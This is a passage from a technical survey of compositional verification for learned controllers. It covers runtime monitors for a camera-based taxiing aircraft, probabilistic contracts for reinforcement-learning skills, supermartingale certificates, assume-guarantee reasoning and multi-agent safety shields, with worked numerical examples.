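The assumptions are compact. With three intervals each for position and heading, the resulting automaton has seven states. With 101 position intervals, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

This proves that the plane is safe if the estimates satisfy the assumption. The proof rule also requires a proof that the camera and network satisfy it, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They instead use the assumption as a monitor, and the system aborts as soon as the estimates violate it. In their model, the monitored plane never violated either safety requirement, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitor therefore preserves safety but not liveness. It helps only if the system can abort safely, for example by stopping a plane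 on a taxiway, which isn't possible in the air.

The monitor also depends heavily on the model of the plane's motion, because it receives only the estimates, not the true position. In the model, the sequence of estimates determines where the plane is, since the starting position is fixed and each command has exactly one effect. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip could make the calculated position drift from the true one.

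### What an assumption about images could contain

Proving that a camera-based network meets its contract would require an assumption about its images, most naturally something like "the image shows a taxiway in ordinary daylight through a clean lens". A person can judge whether an image fits this description, but the description has no exact definition in terms of pixels, so a verification program can't use it.

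One checkable alternative is distance from known examples. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose contracts of the form

if |x − c| < r, then label(x) = label(c),

where x is the input, c is the centre of a cluster of known examples and r is a radius. A verifier can try to prove this for all inputs in the region, and a monitor can measure the distance during use and trigger a fail-safe action outside it. The researchers proved safety for 177 such regions in networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In 125 of them, the network never gives a wrong instruction, and in the other 52 it never gives a particular wrong instruction.

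Those networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so nearby inputs describe similar situations. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. A passing shadow can change many of them while the situation stays the same, whereas a distant traffic light turning from green to red may change very few. A region small enough to verify would probably exclude most new images, so the car would keep resorting to its fail-safe action.

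One can also model the camera mathematically or with a learned image generator, and assume that real images match the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when outside conditions disturb them. They instead assume that the network makes errors as often as it did on a test set collected under the same conditions.

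For TaxiNet, they split the test images into bright and dark sets. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For each set and each true state of the plane, they counted how often the network produced each estimate. Combining these frequencies with the controller and the plane's motion gives, for a period of fixed length, a list b of the probabilities of an error from each starting state. Here an error means straying too far from the centre line. It also gives a table A of the probabilities of ending in each safe state. For two periods in a row, the error probabilities are

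b₁ + A₁b₂,

because the plane either fails in the first period or survives it and fails in the second.

The table below gives the worst-case error probability over two periods of 20 steps each, if the plane starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
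| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is far too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one. Separate contracts for each condition avoid this problem, but only if someone can tell which condition applies.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound that holds when lighting conditions change in any order. It requires a condition on the plane's likely position that every lighting period preserves, much like the shared pre-region for the race car. If each period then has an error probability of at most ε, the error probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01, the bound for ten periods is about 0.096.

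This assumption is much easier to test than a condition on individual pixels, but the guarantee is weaker. The calculation treats the measured error frequencies as exact, although they come from a limited number of images. It also assumes that, given the plane's state, the error at each step is independent of earlier errors. Consecutive images from a moving plane look alike, so a network that misreads one because of a shadow may misread the next few in the same way. A controller that recovers from scattered errors may not recover from several identical ones in a row.

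## Deriving subtask requirements from the overall task

For the race car, Ivanov and colleagues proved that no run of the model could fail. Most learned skills do fail occasionally, so engineers have to decide how often each one may fail. They usually start with a requirement on the whole task, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.95". If the task takes five skills in a row and all five have the same target, each must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.99. But if several routes lead to the goal, the target for each skill depends on the route, and the best route depends on how reliable each skill can become.

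### From one probability to a target for each skill

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that chooses the route and the targets together. The 2023 paper by Neary and colleagues extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

Before any training, the designer specifies an entry set, an exit set and a time limit for each skill. The skills must be "composable": each skill's exit set must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside any other skill's entry set. When "fetch" succeeds, for example, the same skills can start next no matter where in its exit set it ended.

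A much smaller Markov decision process, the high-level model, can therefore describe the task. Its states are a goal state, a failure state, and groups of original states from which the same skills can start. Its actions are the skills. Skill c leads to its exit group with probability p_c and to the failure state otherwise.

Neary and colleagues prove that if each skill c succeeds with probability at least p_c from every state in its entry set, then under any meta-policy the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability that this model predicts. They multiply the bounds along each route the meta-policy might take, as for "fetch" and "return" in the first section, and add up the products.

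A program can now work backwards from the 0.95. It looks for the values of p_c with the smallest sum for which some meta-policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the meta-policy runs skill c in state s of the high-level model. The robot must leave each state as often as it arrives there, so for every state except the goal and failure states

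Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′.

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and the sum on the right covers every skill c′ that ends in s. For the goal state, that sum must be at least 0.95. The program is harder to solve than a linear program because it multiplies unknown values of x and p, but the high-level model is small enough for a commercial solver to find the best solution.

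Skills that are not on the chosen route get a target of 0, so they don't need to be trained. Because the program minimizes the sum of the targets, it at first chooses short routes over easy ones. A route of four skills needs targets of about 0.987 each, which add up to 3.95, while a route of five needs about 0.990 each, which add up to 4.95. The program therefore picks the four-skill route, however dangerous its rooms are.

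The algorithm corrects this choice during training. It trains the skill furthest below its target, estimates that skill's success rate from test runs, and solves the problem again with the new estimate as a lower limit on p_c. If a skill uses up its training budget, the estimate also becomes an upper limit, and the new solution may need a different route. The algorithm stops when the predicted success rate passes 0.95 or no allowed set of targets can reach that level.

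### A labyrinth with lava

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth with 12 skills, most of which cross a single room. The agent fails if it touches lava, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. The shortest route uses four skills and goes straight down through rooms with lava.

After 600,000 training steps, two of these four skills had targets of 1.0, evidently because they already succeeded in nearly every test. The success rates of the other two had to multiply to 0.95, so each had a target of √0.95, or about 0.97. But the skill for the upper lava room reached only 0.88 before its budget ran out, because slips kept sending the agent into the lava. No route through that room could succeed more than 88% of the time, so the program switched to a longer route that avoids the lava and uses five skills, each with a target of 0.99. Those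 skills met their targets, and the predicted success rate rose above 0.95.

The whole process took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop. A single policy for the entire labyrinth needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because their method receives the entry and exit sets in advance.

In another version, the agent saw only a small image of its immediate surroundings. The lava skill's success rate reached 0.94 and the predicted success rate for the short route was 0.91, so the program again chose the longer route. The theorem also covers this version, because it concerns how often a skill succeeds, not what the skill observes. But it assumes that something detects when the skill has reached its exit set.

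The experiment most like using a skill library had four labyrinths built from the same six rooms in different arrangements. The agent had to roll a ball to the goal, and each skill received the ball's position relative to the start of its own subtask, so that it would work wherever the room was. The researchers trained skills for the first three labyrinths in turn, reusing old ones where possible. For the fourth, the program found a route that used four existing skills and predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement, without any training or test steps in that labyrinth. The researchers report only the prediction for the fourth labyrinth, but in the second they also ran the combined system, and its success rate matched the prediction.

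### Average and worst-case success rates

In the labyrinth with lava, the researchers estimated each p_c from 300 runs started from random entry states. As with the "return" skill in the first section, such an average can hide a bad entry state. A skill that always succeeds from nine entry states and never from a tenth scores 0.9, but it always fails if the previous skill always ends in the tenth.

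If the test runs start equally often from each of k entry states, the failure rate from the worst state is at most k times the average. For the skill with ten entry states, this limit is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the skill could still fail every time from one of them. If 300 runs produce no failures, engineers can be 90% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.77%, and therefore that the skill succeeds at least 92% of the time from its worst entry state. Showing a 99% success rate from that state with the same confidence would take about 2,300 runs without a failure. The rolling ball has infinitely many possible entry states, so no number of runs is enough unless engineers can limit how much the success rate varies between similar states.

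Sampling error also makes the prediction less certain. A skill with a success rate of 0.99 fails about three times in 300 runs. From that result, we can conclude with 90% confidence only that its average success rate is at least about 0.978, and five such bounds multiply to about 0.89. The algorithm also stops as soon as the predicted success rate passes 0.95, which is more likely after a lucky set of test runs.

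Even so, the predictions closely matched the measured success rates in the labyrinth with lava, so either the skills had no bad entry states or the previous skills rarely ended in them. This is good evidence that the predictions are reliable in that labyrinth. But in a new arrangement, a skill may follow a different skill, and start from a different part of its entry set as a result. The match therefore provides less support for the prediction in the fourth labyrinth, where the researchers relied on it most.

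Watson and colleagues avoid this problem for the taxiing aeroplane because their calculation includes the probability of ending in each state. But their table needs a row and a column for every state, so the method is practical only when a few variables describe the situation.

### Planning over a task graph

Testing each skill from the states where the previous skill ends, as in the chain of arm skills described earlier, also avoids the problem. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) do this as part of the search for a route.

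The user describes the task in a small formal language that can express reaching a condition, maintaining a condition throughout, doing one task after another, and doing either of two tasks. A program turns the description into a graph in which each point is a region to reach and each arrow is a reach-avoid task. In one example, an agent must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right room, without hitting an obstacle. The graph contains both routes, although the building has no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The gap shows up only when the program tries to train a skill for the arrow between them.

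Each arrow has a weight of −log P, where P is the success rate of its skill. When success rates multiply along a route, their weights add up, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most reliable. For example, success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 have weights of 0.105 and 0.223, which total 0.328, and e^(−0.328) is 0.72, the product of the two rates.

The search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-route method that works outwards from the start. It trains a skill only when it needs the length of that skill's arrow, and it starts the training runs from the states where the best route so far ended. If "fetch" always ended in the one state from which "return" fails, the measured success rate of "return" would be 0, not 0.9.

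Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the agent completes the task with probability at least e^(−cost), where cost is the total for the chosen route. The theorem applies to the true success rates, which the program only estimates from simulated runs. Each rate also holds for only one route, whereas the bound from the racing-car game covers every order of subtasks.

The search may also miss the best route. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route when each arrow has a fixed success rate, but here an arrow's success rate depends on how the agent reached its starting region. Suppose one way of fetching the box succeeds 98% of the time but leaves the robot facing a wall, and "return" then succeeds only half the time. Another way succeeds 97% of the time and leaves the robot facing the counter, and "return" then succeeds 95% of the time. The search keeps the first way because it reaches the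 shelf more reliably, so the overall success rate is 0.49 instead of 0.92. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that they use the algorithm as a heuristic. They also note that the best policy may need to follow different routes from different states in the same region, which their method doesn't allow.

In a simulated building with 16 rooms, their method learned all five test tasks, while the competing methods failed on the longer ones. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has already reached. Without one, the agent must repeat the earlier skills to return to that state.

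### Certificates for every starting state

A proof that covers every entry state would meet the requirement of Neary and colleagues' theorem. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) obtain such proofs for the arrows of the same kind of task graph by training each skill together with a second neural network that serves as its certificate.

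The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity that is not expected to rise from one step to the next, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with £1 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever having £100 is at most 1 in 100. Here, a function V of the state plays the part of the money, and it must satisfy these conditions:

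- V is never negative, and outside the target it stays above some fixed positive number.
- V is at most 1 everywhere in the starting region.
- V is at least λ everywhere in the forbidden region, where λ is greater than 1.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is at most γV, where γ is less than 1.

The system can enter the forbidden region only if V rises from at most 1 to at least λ, which happens with probability at most 1/λ. The system also can't stay outside the target forever with V below λ, because V would keep shrinking on average and eventually fall below its fixed minimum. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

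Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by using the fact that V can rise only so far in one step. If it needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, then

Pr(reach the target safely) ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ.

With λ = 100, γ = 0.99, and the step sizes used in the experiment, the guaranteed limit on failures falls from 1% to less than 0.15%.

The bound applies from every state in the starting region, so it doesn't matter where in that region the previous skill ended. The algorithm works through the graph from the start, and for each arrow it searches for the highest success probability it can prove. It multiplies these probabilities along each route and keeps the highest product.

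In the experiment, an agent had to cross a floor with nine rooms while random noise disturbed every step. The researchers first trained one policy for the whole journey, but they could not obtain any guarantee for it, and it sometimes hit a wall. They then divided the journey into shorter ones between the centres of rooms. The algorithm certified nine of these, with guaranteed success rates between 57.7% and 75.1%. It could not certify the simplest route, through the bottom-right room, but it found another route that combined three skills.

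The guarantee for that route was only 33.0%. To guarantee 95%, each of the three skills would need a proved success rate of about 98.3%. The skills probably perform much better than their proved rates, since none of the paths the researchers plotted touched a wall. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. The proof requires the equations of motion and the probability distribution of the noise. The agent in this experiment has only two state variables, its coordinates on the floor.

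Where such certificates exist, an engineer could remove the time limits on the skills and use the certified values as p_c in the high-level model of Neary and colleagues. The prediction for a new arrangement of rooms would then be a proved lower bound for the mathematical model of the agent, but with values like these the bound would be too low to meet most requirements.

### Learned models of each room

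A warehouse full of people and forklifts is too complex to describe with equations. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) therefore learn a simplified model of each room from simulated runs and measure the model's error.

The designer supplies a map of the rooms and the doors between them. Neural networks learn to group the states of a room into a finite number of abstract states and to predict how these change. At the same time, the agent learns a policy for leaving the room in each direction, using only the abstract states. Since the abstract model is finite, a program can calculate each policy's exact value in that model and then plan a route across the map. The plan may depend on which door the agent entered through, because the same policy can be safe from one door and dangerous from another.

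The error measure L compares the abstract state that the model predicts next with the one that actually follows. It is 0 if the two probability distributions are always the same and 1 if they never overlap, averaged over the situations that the policy encounters. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

|real value − model value| ≤ L × (average length of a run) / (1 − γ),

where the length is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. Nobody knows L exactly, but about 15,000 simulated steps are enough to give an upper bound with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

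The difference between average and worst-case entry states matters again when the rooms are joined. In training, the agent may start anywhere in a room, but in use it enters through a door, so it may spend most of its time in states where the model is poor. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the errors measured in each room still bound the error for the whole map, as long as the training in each room covers every state the agent will visit there. The bound also includes an error term for the learned model of how the agent enters each room, and a constant that can be enormous. If the starting states in training are exactly the possible entry states, a valid constant is the largest ratio, in either direction, between how often an entry state occurs in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, this is already about 14,000.

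The measured errors were far too large for the theorem to be informative. In a simulated grid of rooms and in the video game Doom, the bounds on L ranged from 0.32 to 0.78. With γ = 0.99, even the smallest bound allows the real value and the model value to differ by at least 32, although both lie between 0 and 1. A perfect model would not have helped, because the sampling margin of 0.01 alone allows a difference of 1.

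The model's predictions can still be useful, but users have to judge them by experiment. In the table below, a success after n steps counts as 0.99ⁿ, so the values are lower than the plain success rates in the last column.

| Environment | Predicted value | Measured value | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 opponents | 0.242 | 0.234 | 89% |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 0.165 | 0.167 | 78% |
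| Doom, 20 opponents | 0.087 | 0.069 | 39% |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.138 | 0.075 | 55% |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.434 | 0.010 | 70% |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.004 | 0.000006 | 3% |

The predictions for Doom were good, especially with fewer opponents. In the grid, the model greatly overestimated performance. With nine rooms and three lives, the agent reached the goal in 70% of runs, but the measured value of 0.010 means that those runs took more than 400 steps on average, far longer than predicted. The agent used the same four policies, one for each direction, in every room. They worked fairly well on maps of 9 and 25 rooms but almost never reached the goal on the map of 49.

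### Skills with more than one exit

In the high-level model of Neary and colleagues, a skill either reaches its one exit group or fails. Delgrange and colleagues also count leaving a room by the wrong door as a failure. But a robot that does so may still be able to reach the goal from there, so a single success rate can leave out useful information.

Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, give an example of a room with two exits. One policy leaves by exit 1 with probability 0.2 and by exit 2 with probability 0.4. Another leaves by exit 1 with probability 0.3 and by exit 2 with probability 0.1. Which policy is better depends on what lies beyond the exits. If the rest of the task succeeds with probability u from exit 1 and v from exit 2, the policies succeed overall with probabilities

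0.2u + 0.4v and 0.3u + 0.1v.

The policy that favours exit 1 is therefore better only if u is more than three times v. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.8, the other policy is better and succeeds with probability 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. A planner that counts every unintended exit as a failure would calculate a success probability of only 0.32 for that policy when aiming for exit 2, and only 0.27 for the policy that favours exit 1 when aiming for exit 1. The planner might therefore reject a route that meets the requirement.

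Describing the skill requires a trade-off curve instead of a single number. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the two policies, it leaves by each exit with probability 0.25. Changing the odds gives the other points on the line segment between (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1). The Pareto curve is the set of achievable combinations where no policy can raise the probability of one exit without lowering that of another. Some policy on this curve is best whatever lies beyond the exits, so engineers can calculate the curve before they know the rest of the task.

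Watanabe and colleagues use these curves to analyse large models built from smaller ones. They draw the large models as string diagrams, with boxes for the parts and lines for the connections. The robot may pass through a door in both directions, so it can return to a room it has left. An exact curve may require an enormous number of policies, so their program uses a few of them to calculate an inner and an outer approximation. It then replaces each room with a tiny model containing only these policies and their exit probabilities, joins these models, and calculates approximations for the result. The true probability of reaching the goal always lies between the two final bounds. The method can handle models with billions of states.

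These bounds are proved for models with known transition probabilities. For a learned skill, engineers would have to run each trained policy to estimate its exit probabilities. The resulting curve would cover only the policies they had trained, and a better policy might exist.

Watanabe and colleagues calculate a separate curve for each entrance, but learned skills also have many entry states. Suppose a skill never fails, but from one entry state it leaves by exits 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and from another with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The highest lower bounds that hold from both entry states are 0.4 for each exit. They add up to only 0.8, so a planner that used them would treat the skill as if it might fail 20% of the time. Engineers can reduce this gap by dividing the entry states into smaller groups with a curve for each, but they then need to know which group the previous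 skill will end in.

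## Controllers that act at the same time

When the supply robot's arm and driving skills run at the same time, the arm skill relies on the base accelerating gently, and the driving skill relies on the arm not swinging. Either skill may still be learning, or an engineer may later replace it. Retraining the driving skill changes the transition probabilities for the arm skill, so the arm's earlier test results may no longer apply.

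A contract solves part of this problem, because the arm's proof then depends only on what the driving skill guarantees, not on its current policy. But the proof of each guarantee then relies on the other guarantee. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) acknowledge that this circular reasoning is not always valid, and they prove conditions under which it is valid.

### Why circular reasoning can prove safety

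Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, describe a ring of 16 rooms, each with its own heater, in which every room must stay between 17 and 23 °C. If a room is at T degrees and its neighbours are at L and R, their equation puts its temperature after the next step at

0.055T + 0.45(L + R) − 0.045 + h,

where h is the warming from the heater. Suppose every thermostat sets h = 2.195 − 0.055T, which is within the heater's power. The formula then reduces to 0.45(L + R) + 2.15. If both neighbours are between 17 and 23 degrees, the result lies between 17.45 and 22.85.

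Each room's guarantee depends on its neighbours' guarantees, and because the rooms form a ring, this dependence is circular. The proof is still valid, by induction over time steps. If every room is in range at one step, the guarantees ensure that every room is in range at the next, so rooms that all start in range stay in range.

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, developed proofs for programs that communicate only by messages, specifying each program by a pair of assertions. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, credit them with the definition that makes the induction work. A component with assumption A and guarantee G must satisfy

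G holds at the start, and for every step i ≥ 1, if A has held up to step i − 1, then G holds up to step i.

The starting condition is essential. Kazemi and colleagues point out that if every controller in a network starts outside its safe zone, each one's assumption is already false, so each meets its contract trivially.

The one-step delay matters too. Suppose an engineer writes the contract simply as "A implies G", and the arm swings at step 5 before the base brakes hard at step 6. The braking makes the arm's assumption false for the run as a whole, so the arm has technically met its contract even though it swung first. Abadi and Lamport originally used this form, but in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) they instead required the guarantee to outlast the assumption by at least one step.

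On physical machines, one controller's effect on the other must therefore take at least one step. If a jolt from the base tips the box within the same step, the arm's guarantee for that step depends on the base's guarantee for that step, and the induction fails. Engineers would then need shorter time steps, or an arm skill that can absorb any jolt the base could produce in one step.

### A standoff at a doorway

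Two robots wait on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each will move only after the other has moved. Each robot meets the contract "I eventually move, provided that the other robot eventually moves". It would be circular to conclude from these two contracts that both robots eventually move, and in fact neither ever does.

Abadi and Lamport give an even simpler example. One program keeps setting a variable c to the value of d, while another keeps setting d to the value of c, and both variables start at 0. Circular reasoning correctly proves that both stay at 0, but the same reasoning would also prove that both eventually become 1, which is false. They call such failures "sins of omission", which do not happen at any particular moment, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out.

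The main theorem of Abadi and Lamport therefore requires the assumptions to be safety properties, although the guarantees may include liveness. For example, robot 1 may guarantee that it eventually crosses, provided that robot 2 never enters the doorway before it. An engineer can avoid circular reasoning by first proving that robot 1 crosses, then using that result in the proof for robot 2.

In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982), Misra, Chandy and Smith also prove the two kinds of property differently, safety by induction on the number of messages sent and liveness by arguments like those that show a program terminates. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several valid circular rules cannot prove some true statements, typically about liveness, so a failed circular proof doesn't mean that the system gets stuck. The paper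 also presents a rule without this gap.

Deadlines help here as well, preventing the standoff by demanding more of each robot. Suppose each robot guarantees to move by step 10, provided that the other does the same. A guarantee with a deadline is a safety property, so the one-step definition applies, and robot 1 must move by step 10 unless robot 2 has broken its guarantee by step 9. A robot that is still waiting at step 9 hasn't broken its guarantee, so robot 1 must move even if robot 2 is standing still. A robot that moves only after the other has moved does not meet this contract.

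### Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning

Kazemi and colleagues use contracts to train controllers separately and to bound the probability that all of them meet their requirements. Each controller observes its own state exactly but receives only a rough status for each neighbour. In a network of traffic lights, for example, the status is whether a neighbouring light has fewer than 10 cars waiting, between 10 and 20, or more than 20.

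Each controller trains in a game against an opponent that plays the part of its neighbour. At every step, the opponent picks a status that the neighbour's requirement still allows. The controller sees this status and chooses an action. The opponent then picks the exact state, among those that fit the status, that is worst for the controller. A local value function gives the controller's probability of success in this game. If v₁ and v₂ are the values for two components with requirements φ₁ and φ₂, then

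Pr(φ₁ and φ₂) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The theorem assumes that, given the current states and actions, chance affects the two components independently within each step. A gust of wind that pushes two robots at once would violate this assumption. The theorem doesn't assume that success in one component is independent of success in the other.

The bound can be loose for two reasons. Multiplying the local values lowers it as the network grows, so nine traffic lights with local values of 0.99 have a combined bound of only about 0.91. Assuming worst-case behaviour from neighbours can lower it much more. Besides staying in range, the rooms must reach a temperature between 21 and 22 degrees within 40 steps. With the thermostats described above, they always do, because the largest distance from 21.5 degrees in any room shrinks by at least 10% per step, which brings every room within half a degree of 21.5 after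 21 steps.

In the local game, however, the neighbours' temperatures might jump anywhere between 17 and 23 degrees at each step, which can change the room's next temperature by up to 5.4 degrees. If a neighbour's status shows only whether it is in range and on target, no thermostat can guarantee reaching a one-degree target. For a room that starts outside the target, the local value is 0, so the bound is 0 even though the true probability is 1. The method can also use a rough model of how neighbours behave, and including a limit on how fast their temperatures change would improve the bound.

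If a requirement has no deadline, the opponent can postpone the neighbour's task forever. The local values for the two waiting robots are then 0, so the bound is true but useless. Kazemi and colleagues also state a version of the bound for unlimited time, which takes the worst case only over runs in which the neighbour succeeds. The standoff is a counterexample to this version. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of starting by itself at the first step and can otherwise only follow the other. If one robot moves, the other always follows, so this version gives a bound of 1 × 1 = 1, but both robots move only about 2% of the time.

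The experiments succeeded on small problems. Two simulated robots learned to swap places on a 12-square grid by passing on opposite sides, which always works because their movements are deterministic. The other experiments covered the 16 rooms and a network of nine traffic lights, where no queue could exceed 20 cars for 100 steps. Training on a laptop took only 10 minutes for the rooms and 100 minutes for the traffic lights, partly because identical components can share one policy.

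For the rooms and traffic lights, the researchers plotted the combined system's success rates from 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. These measured rates are not values of the lower bound. The convergence theorem behind the training method applies to tables of values and doesn't cover the neural networks used in these two experiments.

### Shields that allow for teamwork

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from a controller's options, or replaces them after the controller has chosen. Because every remaining action is safe, the controller can keep learning without affecting the safety proof. A single shield for a whole team needs constant communication, so researchers try to give each agent its own.

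Separate shields can be far too strict. At the doorway, each robot can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. If each robot instead has its own shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both must wait forever.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by splitting the team's safety rule into local obligations. If robot 2 is obliged to always wait, robot 1's shield can allow robot 1 to go. Each agent gets a list of allowed actions, and the team must be safe for every combination of actions from these lists. Adalat and colleagues call such a set of combinations a rectangle. Here the rectangle contains two combinations, because robot 1 may go or wait and robot 2 must wait.

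To certify a set of obligations, a program first checks that together they imply the safety rule. It then takes the set W of all states in which no agent has broken its obligation. It removes every state that has no rectangle keeping the team inside W, whatever the agents choose from their lists and whatever the random outcomes are. Removing some states may leave others without a suitable rectangle, so the program repeats this step until W stops shrinking. If the team's starting state is still in W, the shields keep the team safe forever, by the same induction as for the rooms.

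This method lets agents rely on each other in a circle. According to Adalat and colleagues, an earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling requires an order in which each agent relies only on those before it. The drawback of allowing circles is that W contains states of the whole team, together with the status of every obligation, and the number of these combinations generally grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each agent runs its own shield, but the proof has to cover the whole team at once. The method also requires a finite model that includes every possible transition, and each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

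Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents. In one task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields have to keep the runner out of the doorways, because either of the others might step off its plate. If those two agents are obliged to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

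In three of the six tasks, including this one, no ordinary separate shield could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, contract shields raised the reward close to that of a central shield. Safe sets of obligations were sometimes rare. For a line of cars that had to keep a safe distance, the program certified 22 of the 12,001 sets it considered.

During training, another program switches between certified sets of obligations to find one that gives a high reward. It switches only between runs, because a state that is safe under one set may lie outside the certified region of another. The experiments only lightly test this choice, since no task had more than two retained sets with obligations stricter than the safety rule itself. The shields also don't guarantee progress. The runner could obey its rule by never approaching a door, so the evidence that the team performs its task comes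 from the measured rewards.

### Contracts for teams with different abilities

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) write contracts for subtasks without specifying which agent performs each subtask. A contract includes a time limit and a minimum success probability for each step of the subtask, and a rule for choosing the next step. The minimum probability must hold from every entry state, as in the high-level model of Neary and colleagues from the previous section.

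In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze roughly as they would on a chessboard, pressing plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The program assigns agents to steps, trains the agents, measures their success rates and revises the assignments. At one stage, the king succeeded in only 1% of attempts to press a plate behind walls that the knight can jump over, and in 55% of attempts to reach the throne. The program switched to another route and later gave two of its steps to the knight. In the final plan, every step had a measured success rate of at least 98%.

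Klukas and Neary prove that if two components meet their contracts, the pair meets the combined contract. The components must cover different steps, and the assignment must be physically possible, since a knight can't hold down two plates at once. The proof is very short because the team performs only one step at a time, while all other agents follow idle policies that are assumed not to interfere. An idle knight can hold a plate down while the rook moves, but the two never perform separate steps at the same time. The theorem therefore doesn't need circular reasoning and doesn't show that such reasoning is sound. Klukas and Neary leave concurrent steps to future work.

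On three benchmark tasks, all five trained teams succeeded in every final test. Each team had 50 independent tests, so its failure rate is below about 4.5% with 90% confidence. The success rates for individual steps came from 128 runs each, started from sampled entry states. Klukas and Neary caution that these rates are not certified worst-case probabilities.

### Replacing one member of a team

Engineers can replace an agent without redoing the team's proof if the new agent meets the same contract or a refinement of it. Other changes require more work.

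| Change | What engineers must check |
|---|---|
| New policy, same contract | The new policy against the contract |
| New policy behind the same shield | Nothing for safety, but progress needs new tests |
| Lower success probability | The new agent, and the calculation of the team's success probability |
| Stronger assumption | Whether the other agents' guarantees still imply it |
| Weaker guarantee | Every agent that relies on it |
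| Replacement during a run | Whether the new agent's guarantee covers the current state |
| Additional agent | Its neighbours' contracts, or the whole certificate for the shields of Adalat and colleagues |

Each update to a learning agent effectively replaces it with a new one. The agent must meet its contract throughout training, not just at the end, because the other agents already rely on that contract. A shield can enforce the safety part of the contract during this period.

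A small change to one room's thermostat can invalidate the proof for the whole ring. Suppose one thermostat produces 0.45(L + R) + 2.4 instead of 0.45(L + R) + 2.15. If both neighbours are at 23 degrees, the room reaches 23.1 and no longer meets its contract. If all the rooms start at 21.5 degrees, the temperatures still stay in range, and the room with the new thermostat settles at about 22.1. To prove this, engineers would need a narrower range of starting temperatures and a new induction.

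A replacement that meets the written contract can still invalidate the proof if it affects its neighbours in a way the model leaves out. For example, a new heater might keep its own room between 17 and 23 degrees but also blow warm air directly into the neighbouring room. The equation for the neighbouring room would then be wrong, and engineers would have to correct it and recheck that room's contract.

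## How errors in value functions pass through and, or and not

When a designer combines skills with "and", "or" and "not", a program merges their value functions into one and the robot runs a single policy, so the designer doesn't need contracts between the skills. Any guarantee about that policy depends on how accurate the stored values are and how merging affects their errors.

### A red square at the far end of the corridor

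Suppose the supply robot has learned two skills, "fetch something red" and "fetch something square". In each, the robot gets a reward of 2 for reaching an object of the right kind and 0 for any other object, and loses 0.1 per step. A run ends at the first object the robot reaches. The corridor forks two steps to the robot's left, with a red circle one step into one branch and a blue square one step into the other. The only red square is 12 steps to the robot's right.

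For "red or square", the robot can use the larger of the two skills' ordinary Q-values. This is correct because the nearest object that is red or square is either the nearest red one or the nearest square one. *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2019) proved that this way of combining value functions is optimal if transitions are deterministic.

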